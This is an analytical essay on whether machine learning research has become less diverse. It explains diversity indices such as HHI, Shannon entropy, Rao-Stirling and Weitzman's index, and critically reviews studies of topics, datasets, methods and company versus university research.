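Researchers in vision, language and robotics used to need different training and tools. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of what they call unification. Deep learning, from around 2015, removed the need to design inputs by hand for each kind of data. Transformers then replaced the separate network designs that had dominated work on images and text. In 2020 a team at Google cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. In 2023 Google DeepMind extended this approach to robotics with RT-2, which represented each movement of a robot arm as a short string of numbers, so a network trained on web pages and pictures could also control a robot. In situations that the robot's own training hadn't covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

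Sharing one architecture across fields helps produce new ideas, if these mostly come from combining old ones. A trick that works on text is easy to try on images, and researchers in both areas can read one another's papers. Fishman and Hancox-Li acknowledge these benefits and compare transformers to the shared objects that let scientists from different traditions work together.

Critics doubt the rest of the case for unification. Physicists value a unified theory because it explains many facts at once, but nobody can yet explain why a transformer does well on both sentences and photographs. It may use the same mechanisms for both, or it may in effect be several separate models combined. People who expect one model to work everywhere are also tempted to skip consulting the experts who know what can go wrong in a hospital or a courtroom.

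Fishman and Hancox-Li's strongest point is that several adequate methods may serve science better than the single best one. A biologist who gets the same answer from two unrelated methods, for example, has good reason to believe it. If each method errs 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they share all their weaknesses, which makes the second check worthless. The alternatives must be good enough to use, though, and neglected methods seldom are.

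One example used to argue for focus weakens the claim that ideas spread only when researchers share a design. Transformers succeeded with images partly because of engineering improvements unrelated to attention. Researchers applied those improvements to older convolutional networks without much trouble, and the networks became competitive again on large image datasets.

### New branches on the same tree

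A dominant paradigm can contain a lot of variety, including ideas that began outside it. Diffusion models are again an example. The idea came from outside the mainstream, but Ho and colleagues built their network from mainstream parts. Its backbone was a U-Net, a design other researchers had published in 2015 for outlining cells in microscope images, and it included attention layers of the kind transformers had made popular. Sohl-Dickstein had neither available when he wrote up the idea. Part of the five-year delay may therefore have been the time mainstream researchers took to develop these components, in which case having fewer of them would have meant a longer delay. The specialties within language-model research, such as efficiency and evaluation, could also become fields of their own.

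The critics answer that the branches share the same foundation. Nearly all of them train large neural networks on the same type of chip with backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight contributed to the error. If that foundation has a fault, every branch has it, so pursuing several branches offers little protection.

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two designs that mainstream research has not produced. Real neurons send signals only when their inputs change, which saves a lot of energy. Researchers have proposed artificial "spiking" networks that work this way since the 1990s, but ordinary chips run them badly and few people adopted them. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial ones add first. Copying this would often take one changed line of code, yet it never spread either. The difficulty of running spiking networks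 could explain their neglect, but it can't explain the neglect of the second design. Perhaps that design doesn't help, or perhaps few people tried it because copying the brain was no longer a goal. Finding out would require a proper test at scale.

### Crowds that follow a breakthrough

Even if machine learning became more concentrated after 2012 and radically new ideas became rarer, that wouldn't show that concentration caused the decline. When someone finds a method that works, sensible researchers move to it, and for some years developing it is the best use of their time. The breakthrough would then have caused both the concentration and the lull in new ideas.

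The example of 100 researchers and two approaches shows how large this effect can be. Suppose B's chance of success with unlimited staff stays at 20%, and a breakthrough raises A's.

| A's chance with unlimited staff | Best split, A / B | Success with all 100 on A | Success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 / 50 | 0.199 | 0.333 |
| 60% | 68 / 32 | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| 90% | 86 / 14 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

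The best gap between the two groups is 20 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's odds to B's. As A improves, the ideal field becomes more concentrated, and putting everyone on A becomes nearly harmless. Doing so lowers the chance of success by 13 percentage points when the approaches are equally good, but by only half a point when A is almost sure to work. The fact that 86% of a field works on one method is therefore not enough to tell whether the field is too concentrated.

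Critics object that the calculation takes the odds as known. Deep learning took over after a network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and Donoho agrees that the attention and money came after the win. But he argues that other designs, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have given the same improvement, and that any of them might have attracted the investment and follow-up work if someone had entered it that year. The crowd would then have followed a breakthrough and still have gathered around the wrong approach. Fishman and Hancox-Li add that lock-in makes B's chances look worse each year even though B itself hasn't changed. They think the only way to find out B's real chances is to put similar effort into it. Nobody has done that, so Donoho's counterfactual remains an informed guess.

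Researchers have at least shown that they can leave a method they have invested in. By 2017, language researchers had spent years on recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another, but they abandoned them for transformers within a few years because transformers were easier to scale. This is evidence against the strongest form of lock-in, but the change was small because transformers ran on the same chips, with the same software and training procedure.

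## How research diversity is measured

Measures of research diversity start with a set of papers sorted into categories. An analyst then works out each category's share of the total, and perhaps how different the categories are, and uses a formula to combine the results into a single score. The formula is the easiest step to check, but earlier choices, such as how to sort the papers, often affect the score more. When language researchers moved from recurrent networks to transformers, sorting papers by network design would have shown the field narrowing, while sorting them by problem would have shown almost no change.

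### Choosing the papers

To build their corpus, the collection of texts they would study, Klinger and colleagues had to decide which of the 1.84 million papers on arXiv up to August 2020 were about AI. Authors on arXiv label their own papers by subject. Four of the labels cover AI and machine learning directly and yielded just under 89,000 papers, but someone who uses a neural network to read medical scans may not choose any of them. Klinger and colleagues therefore listed the words that are unusually common under the four labels, added words that appear in similar contexts, and included any other paper that used enough of them. They had to judge how many were enough. With a low threshold, the procedure included economics papers, because these share words such as "agents" and "incentives" with AI papers.

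To compare companies with universities, Klinger and colleagues also needed to know where the authors worked. One database filed DeepMind's papers under Google, and another had no entry for OpenAI, so they corrected both using the lists of papers on the two companies' websites.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) instead uses 494,311 published papers from conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. The journal articles lean towards older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, and the conference papers towards robotics and deep learning. Journal output grew 18-fold over the period and conference output 8-fold. Mixing the two therefore shifts the corpus towards the journals' subjects even if nobody changes what they work on, and it probably makes the move to deep learning look weaker than it was at the conferences.

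### Sorting papers into topics

The easiest way to sort papers is to use labels that already exist. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) compares academic and industrial AI papers by the topics that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, assigns to them. But such labels go out of date. On arXiv, the subjects typical of the "neural and evolutionary computing" label became less prominent in the 2010s, just as neural networks were taking over the field. Klinger and colleagues suggest that researchers developed many of the new techniques in computer vision and language, which have labels of their own. Keyword counts like Khanbayov and Kurban's are easy to check, but researchers have to know which words to look for.

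A topic model identifies the topics in a set of papers without a predefined list of subjects. The best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), makes the simplifying assumption that an author chooses each word by drawing a topic at random from the paper's own mix of topics, then drawing a word from that topic's list of probabilities. The algorithm estimates the mixes and word probabilities that best account for the papers. A paper might come out as 60% one topic, whose likeliest words are "reward" and "policy", and 40% another, whose likeliest words are "robot" and "arm". A person then names the topics. Averaging the mixes over all papers gives each topic's share of the field.

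With LDA, the researcher has to fix the number of topics in advance. Klinger and colleagues mainly used a newer algorithm, topSBM, which links words that occur in the same abstracts and groups those with unusually dense links. It sets the number of topics by searching for the grouping that gives the shortest description of the data. On their corpus it found 750 topics, and they removed 193 that each appeared in more than a tenth of the papers. Most of these were stock academic phrases, but the rule would also remove any research theme that had spread that widely, which is a risk in a study of concentration.

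Zhou and colleagues used a variant of LDA that accounts for each paper's year and whether it appeared in a journal or at a conference. They tried seven settings between 50 and 500 topics and chose 150 because it best balanced two qualities: a topic's main words should tend to occur together, and they should not also be the main words of other topics. These are sensible tests of whether topics are readable, but they don't test whether 150 is the right number for judging how concentrated a field is. Zhou and colleagues checked that their results held with 100 and 200 topics.

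Researchers can also measure diversity with text embeddings. A language model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups documents with similar lists. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) applies this method to education research proposals at the US National Science Foundation, using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers.

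Categories found by an algorithm can be unstable. *Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools* (2026) sorted a body of publications into 15 themes, then repeated the sorting 20 times, each time with a half of the publications. It counted a theme as recovered if its old and new versions overlapped by at least half. Only six of the 15 themes reappeared in at least 90% of the repeats, and nine in at least half of them. Such instability could easily produce a small change in a diversity score. Klinger and colleagues guarded against it by refitting LDA 20 times on a sample of 50,000 papers, with a random number of topics between 200 and 400 each time, and checking whether the trend held.

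### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) argues that ecologists, economists and others who measure diversity all combine the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than fifteen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but much less disparity, and Stirling would call the beetles less diverse.

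Variety, balance and disparity are hard to separate, because drawing up categories requires first judging how different things are. A list of power sources may count renewable energy as one entry or as six: wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas. Large language models can likewise count as one topic or several.

### Indices that use only shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the shares:

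HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²,

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. It is the probability that two papers picked at random are on the same topic. Suppose a field has four topics with 25% of the papers each. The HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, it rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The inverse, 1/HHI, is easier to read as an "effective number of topics", meaning the number of equally large topics that would give the same score. In the example, it falls from 4 to 1.9.

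Shannon entropy, from information theory, measures how uncertain one would be about the topic of a randomly chosen paper:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

Shannon entropy, H, is zero when all papers are on one topic and highest, at ln n, when all n topics are equally large. Raising e to the power H converts it into an effective number of topics. For four equal topics this number is 4, the same as the inverse HHI. For a 70/10/10/10 split it is 2.6, compared with 1.9 for the inverse HHI.

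The two numbers differ because squaring makes small topics almost vanish. As van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains, both belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q to 0 counts the topics, setting it to 2 gives the inverse HHI, and as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the entropy version. A higher q gives more weight to the big topics, so it is better for checking whether one method has taken over, while a lower q is better for checking whether small directions are dying out. Unlike the raw HHI and entropy, every score in this family doubles when two equally diverse fields with no topics in common are merged.

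The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is another way to describe shares. It is half the average gap between two categories picked at random, divided by the average share:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the share of category i and x̄ is the average. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 0.45 for the 70/10/10/10 split. Zhou and colleagues apply it to topic shares. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, accepts an earlier argument that the Gini coefficient is a perfect indicator of balance, but points out that it doesn't measure variety. A field with two equal topics and a field with a hundred equal topics both score 0. The name is also a trap, because Stirling and others use "Gini" for 1 − HHI, which is a different quantity.

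### Indices that use distances

All of these formulas treat any two topics as equally different. Suppose somebody relabels the 70% topic in the example as two near-identical topics of 35% each, while the research itself stays the same. The HHI drops from 0.52 to 0.275, close to its value for the balanced field. The entropy version of the effective number rises to 4.2, which makes the crowded field look more diverse than the balanced one.

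The Rao-Stirling index deals with this by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them:

Rao-Stirling = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j,

where dᵢⱼ runs from 0 for identical topics to 1 for topics with nothing in common. It is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. When every distance is 1 it equals 1 − HHI, so in the example it falls from 0.75 to 0.48 as the first topic grows. If the two topics created by relabelling are only 0.1 apart, they add 2 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the index, which becomes 0.50. Had the distance been zero, it would have stayed at 0.48. (Stirling and van Dam count each pair of topics once, so their formula gives half of these values. Studies that use different conventions can't be compared directly.)

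Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built an index from distances alone. It works recursively. Remove one item from the set, and the diversity of the whole is the diversity of what remains plus the distance from the removed item to its nearest neighbour among the rest. Different orders of removal can give different totals, and the index takes the largest:

V(S) = maxᵢ [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)].

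The calculation also produces a family tree of the items, called a dendrogram, whose total branch length is V. In *What to Preserve?* (1993), Weitzman applied the calculation to the world's fifteen species of crane. The hooded crane's DNA differs by 7 units from that of its nearest relative, while the sandhill crane's differs by 114 units from that of its own nearest relative, so losing the sandhill would reduce diversity by roughly sixteen times as much.

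| Shares of the topics | HHI | Effective number (1/HHI) | Effective number (entropy) | Gini | Rao-Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| 35 / 35 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.275 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

The last column leaves out the constant that Weitzman assigns to the first item. His index is 3.0 whether the field is balanced or crowded, because the formula doesn't include each topic's share. Klinger and colleagues note that a field could put nearly all its effort into one topic and still score very high if it kept many small, unusual ones.

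Weitzman's index counts an approach the same whether it has one unfunded researcher or ten thousand researchers. This is a defect or a merit depending on why one wants diversity. If new ideas come from combining old ones, it matters that somebody still knows each old idea well, and the index comes close to measuring that. The index isn't much use if diversity is a hedge against the failure of the leading approach. Stirling makes a similar objection in conservation, where disparity alone doesn't distinguish a species with a healthy population from one that is about to die out.

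Stirling also proposed a more general formula, Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢpⱼ)^β, in which the exponents set the weight of each property. When both exponents are 1, it is the Rao-Stirling index. Setting α to 0 removes the distances, leaving a measure of balance, and setting β to 0 removes the shares. Stirling doubted that any single index could be definitive, and recommended varying the weights to see how much a conclusion depends on them.

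Klinger and colleagues came close to following that advice. They computed three versions each of a pure measure of balance, Weitzman's index, and the Rao-Stirling index. They then rescaled each of the nine series by its own average and spread to make the charts comparable. The rescaled series show whether diversity rose or fell, but not by how much, because a tiny change can look as large as a collapse.

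### Where the distances come from

Researchers have to estimate the distances that were given in the example, and how they do so can matter as much as which index they choose. Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they tend to appear in the same papers. Zhou and colleagues treat them as close if the same people write about both, which they interpret as a sign that knowledge passes easily between the topics. Neither distance directly measures whether two topics use the same method. Machine translation and image recognition have different vocabularies and largely different specialists, so both approaches would probably place them fairly far apart even after transformers became dominant in both.

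Van Dam found a deeper problem, which affects every index built from pairwise distances. For example, two fields might each have three topics, with each topic drawing on three techniques. In the first field, all three topics share one technique and have no others in common, so the field uses seven techniques in total. In the second, each pair of topics shares a different technique, so the field uses six. In both fields, any two topics have one technique in common out of the five they use between them. Every pairwise distance is therefore the same, and the Rao-Stirling index gives both fields the same score.

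Van Dam's solution is to divide the diversity of techniques in the whole field by the average diversity within a topic. The result is an effective number of fully distinct topics, 2.08 for the first field and 1.89 for the second. Ranking the first field higher makes sense if the goal is to have many techniques available to combine, but the order should arguably be reversed if the concern is hidden faults. A flaw in the one technique that all three topics share would affect the whole first field, whereas no single flaw can affect more than two topics in the second. Critics of deep learning describe the first situation when they say that its many branches share one foundation, and none of these indices captures it.

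### Comparing papers without topics

Bekkerman and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, avoided topics altogether. They treated each paper as a list of its terms with the frequency of each, measured how different two such lists are, and averaged this over many pairs of papers. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p and q are the two lists of frequencies and m is their average, then

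distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)].

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two papers' word frequencies, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the papers have no words in common. Suppose one paper is half "neural" and half "network", and another is half "neural" and half "theorem". Each paper's divergence from the average of their word frequencies is 0.5, with the shared word contributing nothing. The distance is the square root of the mean of these two divergences, √0.5, or about 0.71.

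A set of 100,000 papers contains about five billion pairs, so Bekkerman and colleagues drew random samples of 10,000 or 100,000 pairs a year, enough to make the sampling error negligible. Since two random papers have little in common, the average distance is close to 1, around 0.98 when the lists contain only scientific terms. When the distance between two papers falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the share of their terms that match rises by half, from about 4% to about 6%.

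Unlike topic shares, the average distance between papers measures how much papers differ from one another. Suppose one field's papers are split evenly among four topics, with each paper covering only one, while every paper in another field mixes all four equally. Each topic has a 25% share in both fields, so their HHI and entropy are the same. But the average distance between papers is high in the first field and low in the second, where all the papers are alike. Entropy can also be calculated for a single document, as in the study of education proposals, but a field of very broad documents may still be very uniform.

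A weakness of comparing whole texts is that papers can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to research. In health and life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent fall in diversity to standard passages about licences, ethics approval and authors' contributions. Much of the fall disappeared when they removed 105 terms typical of these passages, such as "creative commons" and "informed consent".

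They also report a steady decline in computer science, but they didn't apply that filter there, so some of the decline may have a similar cause. Between 2015 and 2025, the name of one leading conference, "neural information processing systems", rose from 107th to 15th place among the most common computer science terms, and "international conference on machine learning" rose from 257th to 56th. These names probably come mostly from reference lists, which almost doubled in length over those years. But researchers may be citing the same few conferences more often because their subjects really have converged.

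### Counting attention

Researchers in a field can publish on many subjects and still mostly cite the same few papers. The Gini coefficient can measure this too, using each paper's citations instead of each topic's share. If one of ten papers has 91 citations and the other nine have one each, the coefficient is 0.81, close to the 0.9 it would be if one paper had all the citations. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) computed this coefficient for each subject and year in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They also measured how stable the ranking of papers was by correlating the order of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next.

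Citation concentration and topic concentration need to be measured separately, because a field can have one without the other. If a field has ten equally large topics, each with one famous paper that everybody on that topic cites, the Gini coefficient of citations will be high, but the HHI of the topics will be as low as it can be for ten topics. In a field devoted to one method, thousands of papers could each receive a handful of citations, which would make the HHI high and the Gini coefficient low.

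### Unequal samples and uneven years

Small samples look concentrated even when the research behind them isn't. Suppose a field spreads its work evenly over 100 topics. The expected HHI of a sample of n papers is then 1/100 + 0.99/n, which gives an effective number of about 91 topics for 1,000 papers but only about 34 for 50 papers. A university that publishes little would thus look narrower than one that publishes a lot, and a field's early years would look narrower than its later ones.

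To compare the research diversity of companies and other institutions on equal numbers of papers, Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers at random from each group, computed the diversity indices, and repeated the procedure 30 times. When they compared individual institutions, they adjusted statistically for the number of papers.

The growth of AI research also affects which topics a topic model finds. In the arXiv corpus, 94% of the AI papers appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018. A model fitted to all of them can separate recent work into narrow topics, but may lump older subjects such as expert systems into a few broad ones. Earlier years would then score as more concentrated than they were, which could hide a real narrowing later on. To test for this, Klinger and colleagues built a second corpus with 1,000 papers from each year from 2010 to 2020 and fitted new topic models to it. This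 gives each year equal weight but leaves out research from before 2010.

A diversity index can fall as a field grows even if no topic shrinks, and resampling can't solve this problem. Suppose the field with four equal topics publishes 1,000 papers a year, 250 on each topic, and later publishes 2,500, with 1,750 on the first topic and 250 on each of the others. The effective number of topics falls from 4 to 1.9, although every topic still has at least as many papers as before. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas that a growing community explores. It would help if studies reported the number of papers on each of the smaller topics alongside the index.

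### What papers leave out

Every index based on paper counts gives the same weight to a paper that took a student three weeks and a paper about a training run that cost millions of dollars. If each paper on the dominant topic in the 70/10/10/10 field costs ten times as much as a paper on any other topic, the dominant topic accounts for 96% of the spending, and the effective number of topics falls from 1.9 to 1.1 when weighted by money. Machine learning may be more concentrated when measured by computing power than by papers, since training the largest models uses so much computing power. But few projects publish their costs, so researchers count papers instead.

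Measures based on papers also miss unpublished research. Klinger and colleagues point out that arXiv leaves out work that companies keep private. They expected this work to be mostly applied research and thought including it would have made their corpus less diverse. If so, the public record makes the field look broader than it is. But a company may also keep a new method private because it works and rivals don't have it. Leaving out such unusual directions makes the field look narrower. Nobody outside the companies can tell which error is larger.

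## Whether machine learning research has narrowed

By the available measures, the range of topics in machine learning research grew between 2012 and 2017, then stopped growing. Over roughly the same period, papers became more similar in their methods and vocabulary. Whether the field has narrowed therefore depends on what is measured, and the evidence on topics, methods, datasets and institutions varies considerably in quality.

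### Topics before the language-model boom

Klinger and colleagues have the fullest data up to August 2020, taken from the 1.84 million papers then on arXiv. AI grew so fast that it made up 20% of all papers posted there in the first half of 2020. Topics typical of computer vision and language grew quickly, as did recommendation systems, robotics, and work on health, education and ethics. Security also grew quickly, partly because researchers had learned that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. Symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, lost ground. From the mid-2010s, statistical methods outside deep learning also lost a little ground.

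Three measures of diversity were each calculated in three settings. Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose steeply after 2012 and were flat from 2017. Weitzman's index, which ignores how many papers each topic has, changed more smoothly and in most settings levelled off earlier. In one setting it kept rising until it dropped in 2020, possibly only because the data for that year are incomplete.

AI research became more diverse while deep learning was spreading, probably because researchers took the new method into subjects where AI had been little used. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which deep learning took over after 2012 and squeezed out everything else. Klinger and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with a narrowing, and say that diversity has "perhaps even started to decline". That reading is generous, because the results show a plateau. A field that stays near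 its highest recorded diversity hasn't become narrow in any ordinary sense, though it is fair to worry when a field grows this fast without becoming more diverse.

The plateau itself held up after a switch to LDA, with equal weight for every year, and with a wider definition of AI that included papers linked by citations to a sample of 10,000 from the corpus. Diversity again rose in the mid-2010s and then stalled, and in some versions it fell. Weitzman's index gave different results, especially with LDA.

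None of these tests accounts for changes in who posts on arXiv. Some groups of AI researchers began routinely posting preprints before others did. As each group joined, the papers on arXiv would have become more varied even if the field had not, and the variety would have stopped rising once most groups were posting. This could explain some of the rise after 2012.

### Language models at the conferences

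Those data end before the boom in language models. At the five leading conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, papers with a language-model keyword made up less than 4% of papers in 2022, 7.8% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025. The share for diffusion models rose from 1.5% to 10.6% over the same period. Unless many papers carry both keywords, the two topics together accounted for more than a quarter of papers at these conferences in 2025.

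The change is sharpest at ACL, the main conference for language processing. Five ACL papers had the exact label "large language models" in 2022, compared with 447 in 2025, or about one in ten. Khanbayov and Kurban write that the top five topics there make up a steadily rising share of papers, though they give no percentages. Machine translation, once ACL's leading topic, peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. The number of papers on older tasks, such as identifying which meaning of a word is used in a sentence, has levelled off or declined.

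Keywords go in and out of fashion, so these counts may exaggerate the change. "Neural machine translation" referred to a particular way of translating with neural networks. A researcher who now translates with a general-purpose language model may never use the phrase, even though the problem is the same.

Older topics persist at the broader conferences. Reinforcement learning appeared in 5.6% of papers across the five conferences in 2017 and 6.1% in 2025, while the number of papers on it rose from about 138 to 1,202 a year. Some of the recent growth probably comes from researchers who use it to train language models. Khanbayov and Kurban see NeurIPS, the largest of the five, as the clearest counterexample to the idea that language models are replacing everything else, because established subjects still produce many papers there, even though their share has fallen.

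They counted topics but did not calculate a diversity index, and any such index would depend heavily on how language models are divided into topics. If language models are a single topic, with 18.8% of the papers in 2025, the effective number of topics (the inverse of the HHI) can be no higher than about 28, even if each remaining paper has its own topic. If language models are split into ten equal topics, the limit rises to about 280.

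There is some reason to count them as several. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped about 104,000 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics, based on the meaning of their titles and abstracts. By 2025, reasoning, long inputs, and training models to match people's preferences each had over 200 papers a year. They found that work on graph neural networks, which learn from data such as social networks or molecules, was flat or falling, while Khanbayov and Kurban found it growing steadily. The disagreement may come from which papers each team collected, because Xue and colleagues have only part of 2025.

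### Papers that read more alike

Topic counts can miss a change in how people work. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman and colleagues measured the average distance between papers in about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. When they compared papers by their scientific terms, the distance in computer science fell by 0.016 over the decade. Up to 2022 it fell by about 0.0019 a year, compared with 0.0003 in physics and 0.0002 in mathematics, where they consider the trend practically flat. If the distance began near 0.98, the share of terms that two random computer science papers have in common rose from about 4% to about 7%, so they are still mostly about different things.

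Standard passages account for most of the apparent convergence in biomedicine, and computer science papers have also become more uniform in format. Between 2015 and 2025, the share that follow the same order of abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references rose from 25% to 55%, and the share with an explicit "method" section rose from 11% to 45%. But a few shared headings can hardly make papers of several thousand words much more similar.

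Reference lists are a more plausible cause of the fall in distance, because computer science papers increasingly name the same few conferences in them. Both trends slowed after 2022. The average computer science paper had been gaining about two references a year and has since gained 0.4 a year, while the fall in distance slowed from 0.0019 to 0.0011 a year. However, physics papers also gained about 1.5 references a year up to 2022 without becoming noticeably more alike. Deleting the reference lists and measuring the distance again would test this explanation.

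Some of the convergence must be real, because many of the terms that became common are unrelated to format. "Language model" rose from 970th to 28th among the most common computer science terms, and "fine tuning", training an existing model further for a particular use, rose from 771st to 41st. "Learning rate" rose from 249th to 46th, and "batch size" entered the list at 60th. Both are settings researchers choose whenever they train a neural network, whether on photographs, proteins or text, so the measure picks up shared methods even among papers on unrelated topics. Over the same decade, "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th and "image processing" from 133rd to 491st.

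The measure covers all of computer science, however, which limits what it can show about machine learning. If machine learning papers were as varied as in 2015 but made up a larger share of computer science, two random papers would more often both be about machine learning, and the average distance between papers would fall. This growth in machine learning's share may explain much of the decline that Bekkerman and colleagues measured.

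### Datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers used datasets from 2015 to 2020, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to tasks and datasets. Within individual tasks, such as recognising objects in images, researchers relied on fewer and fewer datasets. They often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, and made comparatively little use of the new ones that colleagues kept building for the task at hand. Language tasks were a partial exception. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

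The most popular benchmarks have since changed. According to Xue and colleagues, the number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022, although the total number of papers at the conferences they cover kept rising for two more years. Since 2023, the use of three tests for language models has grown rapidly: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words) and MATH (competition mathematics). COCO, an older set of labelled photographs, is now also used to test models that handle both text and images.

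This turnover shows that the field can leave a dataset behind, but it could still be moving from one crowded dataset to another. Xue and colleagues did not calculate how concentrated dataset use is, so their results don't directly update the earlier finding. They found that papers presenting a new dataset or benchmark rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025. This increase may not spread researchers out, because the earlier study found that many new datasets attract few users, and nearly all the most common themes of the new benchmarks concern large language models.

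Their yearly counts are less reliable at the start and end of the period. For 2020 they include 264 papers from a group of five machine learning conferences, but three of those conferences alone accepted 3,665 papers, according to Khanbayov and Kurban. By the same comparison, at least 5,000 papers are missing for 2025. The peak for ImageNet falls in the middle of the period, where coverage is better.

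### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also found that samples of 1,000 AI papers involving companies were less diverse than equal samples without them, on all nine versions of the diversity indices. Companies account for about 10% of the institutional participation in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in the rest of the archive. They favour language, vision, computing hardware, recommendation systems and advertising. They do less work on medical scans, pandemics, law and ethics, and on methods outside deep learning.

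To see whether this holds for individual organisations, they ran regressions on 188 institutions with at least 75 AI papers each, covering 2018 to 2020. The regressions estimate how much being a company changes an institution's diversity score, after accounting for the year and the number of papers. The published table marks all 18 company coefficients as statistically significant, but the t-values printed underneath do not support this. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. By the usual convention it should be above about 2 or below about −2, and only five of the 18 are. Eleven miss even the loosest threshold in the table's key, including one with a t-value of −0.32, which is no evidence of a company effect.

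Half of the 18 estimates have a deeper problem because they come from versions of the model that give every institution its own baseline. Google was a company in all three years, so its baseline already includes any effect of being a company, and the model can't separate the two. The company coefficient then depends on technical choices about which baselines to leave out. Klinger and colleagues note that the company effect is stronger in these versions, but the increase has no clear meaning.

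This leaves nine usable estimates. Eight are negative, as the researchers expected, but only two have t-values beyond 2, and all nine describe the same 188 institutions. Each institution appears three times, once for each year. If its three scores are nearly the same and the calculation treats them as independent observations, even those two t-values are too large.

The comparison of samples is therefore better evidence than the regressions, and the two need not conflict. Each company might study as wide a range of topics as a university with similar output, while all the companies study the same topics. Company papers taken together would then be narrow even if no single company was unusually narrow. After adjustment for size, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were also among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error are wide.

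Companies write a minority of the papers, so they could narrow the whole field only by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author average 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. They still receive about twice as many citations as other papers from the same year, on similar topics and with similar numbers of authors. About 60% of company papers also have a university author, and the universities that work with companies most are among the most cited. Companies may be setting the research agenda, or they may simply be hiring leading researchers and working with leading universities. Klinger and colleagues say their descriptive analysis can't establish causation, and suggest following researchers as they move from universities into industry.

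### More subjects, fewer methods

A field can add subjects and lose methods at the same time. For example, it might begin with four equal subjects, each with its own method, and end with eight equal subjects that all use neural networks. The effective number of subjects would rise from four to eight while that of methods fell from four to one. Something like this probably happened in machine learning between 2012 and 2017. It would explain why topic diversity rose as deep learning spread, and why papers on unrelated subjects now report the same training settings.

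The narrowing of methods is harder to measure. Koch and Peterson's work on families of methods ends in 2018, and the full-text comparison covers all of computer science. A few recent counts also suggest that methods have narrowed. State space models, which process text by updating a compact running summary, are among the main alternatives to transformers. At the conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, papers on these models rose from three in 2023 to 42 in 2025, which was still about one paper in 470. Most state space models are neural networks trained by backpropagation, so even this alternative is mostly within deep learning.

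The range of methods matters more for breakthroughs than the range of topics, because topics that all rely on deep learning share its faults. A wide range of topics still makes researchers more likely to notice those faults, since someone working on proteins or robots may run into a failure that language researchers never see.

### Whether AI tools will narrow the search further

The AI tools researchers now use could narrow their search for ideas by leading everyone in the same direction. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI, which made up about 311,000, or 0.75%, of the total. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same science and used text embeddings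 to measure the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. After 1,000 repeats, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

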